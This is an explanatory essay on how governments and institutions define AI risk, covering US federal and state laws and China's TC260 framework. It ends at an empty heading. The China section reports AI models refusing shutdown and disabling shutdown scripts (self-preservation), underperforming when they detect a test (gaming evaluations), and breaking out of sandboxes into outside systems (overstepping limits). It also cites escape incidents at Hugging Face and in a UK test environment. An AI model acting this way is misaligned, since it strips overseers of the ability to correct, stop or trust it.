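# How states and institutions dispute the definition of AI risk

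## What a definition of AI risk decides

"AI risk" means the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might do. Governments, international bodies, companies and researchers all use the term, and nearly all of them say they want AI to be safe, but they disagree about what the danger is.

States and institutions define AI risk differently in their own documents, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares several of them. One American framework describes the qualities of a trustworthy system instead of prescribing a list of dangers. A Chinese framework separates dangers inside the technology (in models, data and systems) from dangers in its use, including "cognitive" and ethical ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models names four dangers: cyberattacks; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear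 weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system.

Governments define AI risk differently partly because they believe different things about the technology. The word "AI" is also ambiguous. In Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026), Sarosh Nagar pointed out that some people use it to mean chatbots, others everyday machine-learning software, and others machines that exceed human abilities. But two governments with the same beliefs and vocabulary could still define AI risk differently, because a definition involves choices that can't be settled by measurement.

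### Five choices

Anyone who writes a definition of AI risk into a law or policy has to decide what the rules govern, which harms count, whose harms count, how much risk triggers a duty or a ban, and who judges. In *Risk*, a 1989 guide for the US National Research Council, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued that how risk is defined can change the outcome of policy debates, how money is divided among safety measures, and how political power is distributed.

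Two hypothetical cases illustrate the choices. In one, a welfare agency screens claims with software that wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people every year. In the other, a powerful general-purpose model makes biological weapons slightly easier to build, and each year there is a small chance that someone uses the model to build one and releases it.

Rules can apply to a trained model, a product built from it, a service, a company, or a whole country, as export controls do. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the EU's AI Act of 2024 as essentially product-safety law, which holds AI systems to common European requirements that tighten as the risk rises. That approach suits the benefits software, which has a fixed purpose and an error rate that an inspector can check. It suits the weapon case less well, because Chin places the hazard (the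 thing that can cause harm, whether or not it does) in the model's own capabilities, since the same biological knowledge can serve medicine or an attack. The release of the biological agent is then the event, and the deaths are the consequence. A regulator who accepts that analysis will want to govern the model and its developer long before anyone builds a product. Some harms have no obvious target for regulation, because they arise when several AI systems interact and nobody can trace the cause to one of them.

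A definition of AI risk also decides which harms count. Fischhoff observed that a definition with a single dimension, such as deaths, favours technologies that do damage in many different ways, as AI seems to. A regulator who counted only deaths would record almost nothing at the welfare agency. Fischhoff also counted worry as a harm, because people who fear an accident lose time and peace of mind even if it never happens. Including worry raises the awkward question of whether to count the worry people actually feel or only the worry they would feel if they knew what the experts know.

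Whose harm counts often depends on the unit of measurement, even though the choice of unit may look purely technical. Fischhoff gives an example from work by Crouch and Wilson in 1982. Over thirty years, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply in American mines, while deaths per employee rose slightly. The two measures diverged because each miner was digging more coal. Both figures are correct, but a government that needs a given amount of coal has reason to use deaths per ton, while a union leader has reason to use deaths per employee.

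Thresholds are no easier to set. During the negotiations over the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed a separate definition of "significant risk", reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It combined severity, intensity, probability, duration and the ability to affect one person, many people or a particular group. It gave no numbers or weights, so someone would still have had to decide when the combination was large enough. Chin comes closer to a number, defining "catastrophic" risk as harm on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political and social order. If the invented weapon killed one million people, it would qualify only if it also caused that kind of disruption.

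A definition of AI risk also decides who judges that risk. In *The Risk Game*, Paul Slovic rejected the traditional view of risk as an objective function of probability and consequences, and compared risk assessment to a game whose rules people have to negotiate. He also linked the belief that risks are unacceptably high to public distrust of the industries and institutions that manage them. If he is right, the public could react quite differently to two agencies that announce the same threshold on the same evidence.

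### Probability, severity and objectives

The standard formula for expected harm runs as follows. List everything that could go wrong, multiply the probability of each outcome (*p*) by its severity (*s*), and add up the results:

expected harm = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

Article 3(2) of the AI Act also defines risk as the "combination" of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). Because "combination" is looser than multiplication, the definition gives regulators no rule for comparing a likely small harm with an unlikely enormous one.

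In its general guidelines on risk management, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to the notes to the definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in its *Risk* entry, an effect is any deviation from what one expected, good or bad, and objectives can apply at different levels. Because this definition refers to objectives instead of harm, a ministry whose objective is technological leadership can list a rival getting there first as a risk. Under Article 3(2), it would have to show a harm. An agency whose objective was to cut spending could even count a wrongly refused benefit as a favourable deviation, unless it had also made correct decisions an objective.

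Now put numbers on the two invented cases, and suppose that everyone accepts them. The software certainly harms 1,000 people a year. The weapon has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million. Counting heads, the expected annual harm from the software is 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 people, and from the weapon 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 people. The two risks are exactly equal, which almost nobody will find satisfactory, since a lost benefit is not a death. Any repair to the calculation brings in a judgement, and the ranking follows the judgement:

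| Rule for comparing the two cases | Benefit refusals | Biological weapon | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the people harmed in an average year | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
| Treat a refusal as one-hundredth as bad as a death | 10 | 1,000 | Weapon |
| As above, and treat a million deaths at once as ten times worse than a million separate deaths | 10 | 10,000 | Weapon |
| Count heads, but only among the country's own residents, who would be a tenth of the dead | 1,000 | 100 | Refusals |
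| Count heads, but ignore anything with less than a 1% chance in a year | 1,000 | Excluded | Refusals |
| Count heads, but ignore any event that could not kill 100,000 people | Excluded | 1,000 | Weapon |

Someone who thinks every claimant has a right to a correct decision from the state may refuse to multiply at all, without making an arithmetical mistake. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks*, from the same 1989 volume as Fischhoff's guide, acknowledged that a single summary figure can dissatisfy people who want to weigh different kinds of injury or death separately. It described an alternative in which analysts estimate each harmful effect separately.

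Averages also hide timing. Fischhoff noted that expected fatalities do not distinguish a technology with a steady annual toll from one that is normally benign but very occasionally disastrous. Over ten years, the welfare agency will make 10,000 wrongful refusals, while there is about a 99% chance that the weapon will kill nobody. An official who learns only from past incidents will see a serious problem at the agency and, very probably, none with the weapon. Fischhoff suggested that analysts could add a measure of spread to the average. Here the standard deviation, which measures how far results stray from their average, is zero for the refusals and about 31,600 deaths a year for the weapon. It describes the difference between the cases well enough, but people still have to judge how much that difference matters.

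### Facts, values and scope

The table assumed agreement about the facts, but in real disputes people disagree about those too. If one expert puts the yearly chance of the attack at 0.1% and another at 0.001%, the second expert's expected toll is 10 deaths a year, which equals the harm from the refusals if each counts as one-hundredth of a death. Evidence could in principle settle this factual dispute, though evidence about an event that has never happened is hard to get. It can't settle how many refusals equal a death, because that is a dispute about values.

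Disputes about scope concern which harms count as AI risks. Is a wrongful refusal involving a computer an AI risk or bad administration? Does the weapon belong to AI policy or to biosecurity? Older fields faced similar questions. In a 1996 report, the National Academies asked whether a regulator worried about pollution should assess a narrow class of chemicals, such as dioxins, or the thousands of chlorine compounds that include them, and treated the choice as a judgement that science can inform. Fischhoff gave the example of military and civilian nuclear waste, which can be treated as one hazard or two. Grouping can turn a set of minor hazards into a major problem for society, and splitting can do the reverse.

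Disputes about scope are easy to mistake for disputes about fact. Two officials may argue over whether AI risk is "large" when each has a different list of harms in mind. Fischhoff warned that people may disagree more about what risk is than about how large it is.

In practice the three kinds of dispute overlap. Fischhoff described studies that tested many chemicals on small samples. They raised few false alarms but missed real dangers, so their design built a value judgement about which error is worse into the data. Legal duties can also shape the data. Highway-safety laws, for example, changed the number of accident reports independently of any change in the number of accidents. If a country required its agencies to report wrongful refusals but required nobody to report near misses with biological models, after some years it would have strong evidence that refusals matter and little evidence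 about near misses.

### Whether the dispute can end

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that some disputes over a word continue even after people notice they are using it differently, and that the people involved need not be muddled or dishonest. He imagined a championship without points or referees, in a game something like skittles. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for height or spin. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they sincerely think it plays the game best, and no general principle can decide between them. One of his real examples was democracy, which some people take to mean chiefly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, others equal access to office, and others the constant participation of citizens.

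Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use the concept to credit someone with a valued achievement. That achievement must be complex, open to rival descriptions that rank its parts differently, and liable to change unpredictably with circumstances. Each party must know that others contest its use of the concept. All parties must acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, and it must be plausible that their competition sustains or improves the exemplar's achievement.

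"AI risk" fails Gallie's test for a contested concept, because such a concept must name an achievement and a risk is not one. "Safe AI" does better, since everyone values it, it has many parts, and governments rank the parts differently. But it is hard to name a system or a tradition that every government would accept as the model of safe AI, and Gallie required such an exemplar to separate contested concepts from merely confused ones. Negotiators can split a confused term into its several meanings and deal with each, but splitting a contested term will not end the argument, because each party will go on insisting that its own meaning is the important one. The two invented cases suggest that the term is partly confused and partly contested. Nobody needs a common word for refused benefits and biological weapons, but the dispute over which of them deserves the staff and the money would continue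 whatever they were called.

The choice of who judges AI risk can be examined through securitisation, a theory from international relations about how issues are presented as threats so grave that they justify exceptional measures. Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise does. When a state representative calls a development a security problem, he argued, the representative claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against it. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, in *Security* (1998), extended the idea to economic, social and environmental questions and offered a method for distinguishing securitisation from ordinary political argument.

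Applied to AI, the theory predicts that calling a risk a security threat can change who decides how to handle it, even when the probabilities stay the same. A product-safety inspector can deal with faulty benefits software. Once a government describes AI as a threat to the nation's survival, soldiers and intelligence officials have a claim to decide, and the biological weapon gains priority relative to the benefit refusals because it suggests an enemy. The threat may still be real, since officials can securitise real dangers as well as invented ones. Wæver doubted that security language always improves the response to problems such as environmental damage, because it brings to mind threat and defence and gives the state a leading role.

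Buzan and his co-authors held, however, that calling something a threat securitises it only when an audience accepts the claim. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a later review of the theory, collects complaints that they never explained how an observer could recognise acceptance. There may also be several audiences. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but obtained Parliament's approval, which was enough for the policy to go ahead. One scholar in the review proposed a change of policy as the sign that securitisation has succeeded. This test is usable for AI but rough, because policies change by degrees.

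## The United States: national security, catastrophe and falling behind

The United States has several definitions of AI risk, which prioritize different dangers. The federal government under President Donald Trump worries mainly about hostile use of AI and about losing the American lead over China. California and New York have written laws that focus on deaths and property damage from a single incident. A bill in Congress would outlaw some kinds of AI system before they had harmed anyone.

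### From a list of harms to a race

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The framework defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, much as the EU's AI Act does, and lists safety, security, privacy, explainability and fairness among the qualities of a trustworthy system. By that standard, the faulty benefits software in the earlier example is plainly an AI risk, whether or not anyone dies.

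In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. He opened it by warning that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. He also told developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold served as a proxy for harm because the models that needed the most computation in 2023 were also likely to be the most capable.

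Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That June his Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that tested advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department said the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. "Demonstrable" probably refers to capabilities that testers can demonstrate in a laboratory, since nobody has yet carried out a mass-casualty biological attack with AI. The examples did not include discrimination or disinformation, which are harms that have already happened.

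The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in the same direction. It described a race for global dominance in AI and recommended that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. The deletions would change the framework's scope, and NIST could make them without any new evidence about how often AI systems mislead people.

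### A classified test for dangerous models

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, contains the nearest thing to a current federal threshold. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals-intelligence service, then decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, give officials access to it for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

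So an intelligence chief judges the risk by a test that the public cannot see. Only skill at cyberattack counts towards the designation. A model that could help to build the invented biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even though the Commerce Department had named biosecurity as a priority a year earlier. The designation also does not mean that a model is too dangerous to use. Trump wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have access to covered models where appropriate, so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did.

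Intelligence officials have gained influence, as securitisation theory predicts. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October Trump put the director of national intelligence at the head of a new body that also includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary. The theory also predicts exceptional measures, which are harder to find. The June order changed who assesses the most capable models but did not oblige their developers to do anything.

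### The case for treating a rival's lead as the gravest risk

The administration is restrained towards developers because its greatest fear is that a rival will lead in AI. Trump treats a rival's success as a risk, which ISO's definition of risk would allow. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads in AI "wins". If he is right, a rule that slows American companies is itself dangerous.

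David Sacks, a technology investor who served as Trump's "AI czar" and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has given the fullest version of the argument. In June 2026 he put the American lead over China at only six to nine months, so that "every month counts". He warned in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* that an "FDA for AI" could lose the race. (The Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, must approve new medicines before companies can sell them.)

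An agreement by the United States and China to slow down would remove the difficulty, but Sacks doesn't think they can reach one. He said in September that China had "already rejected" slowing down. He also argued that the Soviet Union's nuclear promises could at least be checked, but nobody could tell whether China was keeping a promise about AI: "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

Sacks also denies that the companies are unrestrained without new rules. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he responds to calls from Anthropic and OpenAI for a slower pace. He tells them to go ahead and slow down, since by his account the two companies are the frontier. He argues that they face enormous product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

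The formula for expected harm shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a safety rule lowers the probability of a disaster by *a*, and the disaster would do harm *H*. Suppose the same rule raises the probability that China takes the lead by *b*, and that losing the lead would do harm *L*. The rule is worth having only if

*aH* > *bL*

Sacks argues that *a* is unproven and *b* is large. Trump said in September that the race has no "second place", as reported in Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. On that view, *L* is about as large as a loss can be.

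In June Sacks compared fear of AI to fear of climate change, of which he is also sceptical, and said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe. He added that he was open to evidence, and he described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon". More evidence came in July, when OpenAI's autonomous systems breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) described the breach as the first in a run of incidents in which the company's systems escaped their constraints. By September Sacks was citing the breach himself as a reason for companies to prefer reliability to raw power.

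Some evidence supported him. Late in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model because it failed the company's own safety tests. But liability applies after the harm is done, and no court can collect more than a company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent the largest disasters.

The size of *b* depends on the rule. A 30-day wait before releasing a model equals 11% to 17% of a lead of six to nine months, but it need not shorten the lead by that much, because the company can train its next model while it waits. A duty to report accidents might take some staff time but cause no delay. Sacks's argument is therefore strong against a slow approval system like the FDA's and much weaker against a duty to disclose. It also has little force where the danger comes from a company's own model, because a country that leads the race can still have an accident.

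If nobody can check China's conduct, the United States has good reason not to rely on a Chinese promise, but some domestic rules would be worth having whatever China did. Better inspection methods might one day satisfy Sacks, but they would not address a different reason Trump has given for keeping cooperation limited: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

### Guardrails without a law

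Trump's position has been somewhat less fixed than the slogans suggest. In *Trump warns against slowing down AI but he is not against some guardrails*, Duster (2026) reported on 13 September that Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, but left room for limited safeguards. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" the technology. The same day, he and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord, a one-page commitment that he called "morally binding". The signatories left open whether to turn its steps into law later.

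The accord describes four layers of controls and audits, from internal reviews to outside auditors and company boards. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States examines the accord's wording. By law, the committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the controls, and they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and set standards.

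The administration's rejection of a Chinese promise because it cannot check it is hard to reconcile with its acceptance of an American promise that gives it no new power to check. The administration could fairly reply that American companies, unlike Chinese ones, answer to American courts and police. Trump made a similar point when he described the Department of Justice and the FBI as regulation that the country has "automatically".

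The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that in November Trump told CBS he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He was also open to working on them with Democrats. Later that month, at a summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good". VOA reported that he added, "we have to watch it". These statements are compatible, since Trump accepts safeguards up to the point where the United States would lose its lead, but he has not said where that point is.

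The government has also found risk in a supplier's own safeguards. Pfeiffer and Huo (2026), in *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI*, mention that Anthropic and the White House disagree about how far a company may restrict the use of its products. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the label "supply chain risk", which in American procurement law refers to the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. Anthropic regards limits on use as protection against harm that the AI might do, but for a military customer the same limits create a risk that a tool will be unavailable when commanders want it.

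### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California and New York define catastrophe using numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026. The amendment brought several key definitions into line with California's, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

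*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the amended New York law, which defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to the damage or loss of property worth more than $1 billion, in a single incident. California uses the same figures but also requires the harm to come about in one of three ways: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

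New York's legislators began with a different approach. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes the earlier bill, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the penalties.

| | New York, before amendment | New York, final version | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 |
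| Property damage | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Models covered | Those of companies that had spent over $100 million on training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Over 10²⁶ operations in training |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Set by computing power | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |

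The amendment widened New York's definition of catastrophe by roughly halving the number of casualties required, but it also cut the penalties to a tenth of what they were. The revenue test uses a different kind of proxy from compute, because a company's income is a fair guide to whether it can afford the paperwork but not to how dangerous its model is. A small company with a very capable model will therefore escape the heaviest duties.

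The states' threshold of fifty casualties is tens of thousands of times lower than Chin's several million deaths. The states can set it this low because crossing it doesn't trigger a ban. It mainly determines which dangers large developers must plan for and write about publicly. If the two limbs of the definition are treated as equally bad, they also imply a rate of $20 million per casualty ($1 billion divided by fifty). New York's rate was $10 million before the amendment, and lawmakers probably didn't mean to double it.

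The "single incident" requirement probably excludes more harms than any of the numerical thresholds. Wrongful benefit refusals by the welfare agency would not meet the definition, however long they continued. Neither would a thousand deaths caused by a frontier model's medical advice, if the model advised each person separately. Only ordinary liability law and any other state rules would cover these harms.

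The Trump administration regards state laws of this kind as part of the problem. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that conflict with national policy and to withhold some broadband funding from those states. Sacks wants "one rulebook" instead of differing state laws. State laws already differ less in how they define catastrophe, because New York copied California's definition without federal intervention.

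### Two meanings of superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The bill, which uses no casualty figures, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

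The bill implicitly treats certain capabilities as dangerous in themselves, so a prosecutor would not have to show that harm was likely or how bad it would be. The argument for this approach is that a system far beyond human ability might leave no chance to recover from a mistake, and a law that required evidence of harm would then come too late. The drawback is that lawmakers must list the warning signs in advance and will probably include some systems that would never have hurt anyone. Reason's headline makes the strongest form of this objection, that the list covers AI already in use.

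Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in early December. He was using the language of securitisation to ask for an exceptional measure, but he was in the opposition and lacked the audience in Congress that could grant it.

By then the word "superintelligence", which in the industry usually refers to a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities, had acquired a second meaning. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, keeps the old legal definition for the new name. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations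 or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That definition includes the welfare agency's software, and a ban on superintelligence that used it would also apply to spam filters.

Trump said he ordered the name change because the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The Hindustan Times described the aim as changing public opinion and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. If worry is itself a harm, as Fischhoff held, a new name might reduce that harm without changing the number of accidents.

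So far the order has changed little besides vocabulary. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and a president cannot rewrite statutes. A more consequential clause gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition that reflects the capabilities of the latest systems. A definition limited to those systems could narrow every federal law that relied on it, and AI law might then no longer cover the benefits software at all.

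Compliance has been uneven. Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using it. Giella found that a State Department page describes one initiative as the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times further down. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier models at or near superintelligence in the older sense.

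## China: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against enemies). Chinese speakers can narrow it by adding a word, as in *guojia anquan* (national security), but official documents on AI often use *anquan* alone. A translator into English then has to pick one meaning, and the choice affects what Chinese officials seem to be worried about.

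The main Chinese catalogue of AI risks has been translated into English with both "safety" and "security" in its title. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body, published the first edition in 2024 under the official English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but DataGuidance, a legal information service, called it the "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework". TC260 itself translates *anquan* both ways on the cover of the current edition, as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's own name.

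Diplomats also switch between "safety" and "security". According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that Beijing puts equal emphasis on AI development and security, and promised AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". Both are stock official phrases, and both contain *anquan* in Chinese.

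Suppose a Chinese official announced that the benefits software in the earlier example had an *anquan* problem. If a translator writes "safety", English readers will imagine a program that makes mistakes and needs an engineer to fix it, whereas "security" will make them think of tampering or of a foreign spy service obtaining claimants' records. Wæver treated the word "security" as a claim to special powers, but a Chinese official can use *anquan* when discussing a faulty sensor or a hostile army. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone whether the official is claiming such powers, though the remedy the official proposes is a better guide.

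### Three classes of risk

TC260 published the third edition of its catalogue, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, lists research institutes and companies among the drafters, who worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The second edition had a similarly broad group of contributors, and its acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that edition might serve as a foundation for later policy.

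TC260 sorts risks by where they come from:

| Class | Where the danger comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | Invented answers, biased decisions, poisoned training data |
| Application | Error, misuse or attack when people put AI to work | An AI agent that exceeds its permissions, a robot that injures someone, automated cyberattacks |
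| Derivative | The wider effects of AI on society | Damage to social structures, the environment, culture or ethics; possible escape from human control |

This scope is far wider than California's or New York's. Biased refusals of benefits would count as an inherent risk, with no minimum number of victims. The invented weapon would be covered too, since Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* found that the second edition already listed the spread of nuclear and biochemical weapons knowledge. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary on the third edition, mentions cognitive warfare, the loss of cultural diversity, limits on carbon emissions, and illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security. The framework therefore lists political speech alongside faulty robots, which seems less odd in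 Chinese, which has one word for safety and security.

The framework's classes of risk have changed with the technology. The first edition had only inherent and application risks. The second added derivative risks, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The third has separate entries for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, and for "embodied" AI such as robots. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview on a Hangzhou news site, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained the change by saying that what an agent does in virtual space can now affect the physical world. According to OhmyNews, an appendix on agents calls for each agent to have its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, for a person to approve risky operations, and for the operator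 to cancel an agent's credentials when it is taken out of service.

Appendix 1 of TC260's framework sets out how to grade risks. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades, and the framework's principles base them on the setting in which people use the system, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. Measures should then match the grade. These dimensions are all indirect measures of how often a system fails and how much harm a failure does. The benefits software would probably rate high for setting and scale but low for intelligence. A model that could help to build a weapon might rate very high for intelligence even if hardly anyone used it for biology. Ranking the two still requires a judgement about how much each dimension matters. Such judgements would presumably belong in the detailed rules for each industry that OhmyNews describes.

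### Loss of control, from 2024 to 2026

The three editions differ most in how they treat loss of control. In 2024 TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. In 2025 it added that such a system might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces these changes and mentions a later expert commentary on the regulator's website that described the principle as meant to protect human survival.

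In the 2026 preface, TC260 writes that AI has already begun to show self-accelerating progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI. The committee says it is a matter for attention and vigilance whether the speed and direction of this progress will outrun human foresight and control. The 2025 edition had instead described a leap that might come one day.

The new edition also has a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour. It reports that some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Others broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 credits these accounts to industry reports and names no company, though the last one resembles the breach of Hugging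 Face in July. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also got past the controls of a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times.

Such cases are good evidence that the behaviour is possible, but weaker evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use, because testers often design situations to provoke it. TC260 nonetheless lists refusal to shut down and deception of evaluators as inherent risks, alongside invented answers, and lists a general escape from human control as a derivative risk. Developers can't easily dismiss shutdown refusal and deception as speculation about a distant future when they are listed with ordinary product defects.

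Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of "loss of control" for AI in Chinese writing. In the glossary, the term can mean either that a system stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. A crashed chatbot that its owner could still switch off would meet only the first description, so two officials could both promise to prevent loss of control and mean quite different events.

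### Export controls and closed models

TC260 lists risks from chips, software components and supply chains among AI's inherent risks (Section 2.1.4). It warns that "individual countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to create barriers to development and maliciously block the global AI supply chain, which may cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. The United States is the obvious target, although TC260 doesn't name it.

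Classing another government's trade policy as a flaw inherent in AI looks like a category mistake, because Washington's refusal to sell a chip does not make the chip more likely to fail. But there is a practical case for including supply. If a hospital relies on a foreign AI service and the supplier withdraws it overnight, patients may suffer just as they would if the software broke. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also concerned whether a tool would be available when its user wanted it. This argument applies much better to sudden cut-offs than to "barriers to development", which slow China's industry without disrupting anything already in use. ISO's definition of risk could accommodate both because it refers to objectives, while the EU's would require someone to identify the harm. The word *anquan* makes the entry easier to write, because supply-chain *anquan* is a normal phrase in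 Chinese, whereas "supply-chain safety" sounds strange in English.

The other unexpected entry is in section 2.1.1, on weaknesses in models. TC260 criticises closed models, whose makers keep the inner workings private, because the maker alone designs the safety mechanism. Outsiders have trouble auditing it, users can't adjust it, and it may judge a situation badly. With open models, by contrast, someone can remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy in circulation.

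American debate has more often treated openness as the danger and secrecy as a protection. The Chinese list suits Chinese companies, which have promoted models that anyone can download, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models closed. Some evidence also supports the list. After the July breach, Hugging Face investigated with an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the forensic work. The restrictions hindered a defender, which is close to the failure of judgement TC260 describes.

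Chinese officials could also point to a warning that month in a national database of software flaws about a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*, Anthropic had acknowledged adding tracking code to stop rivals from copying its models. Anthropic was protecting its property and the database's operators were protecting users from hidden code, and both could call this security. Neither example shows that open models are safer overall, because both defenders and attackers can adapt them.

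### Guidance and law

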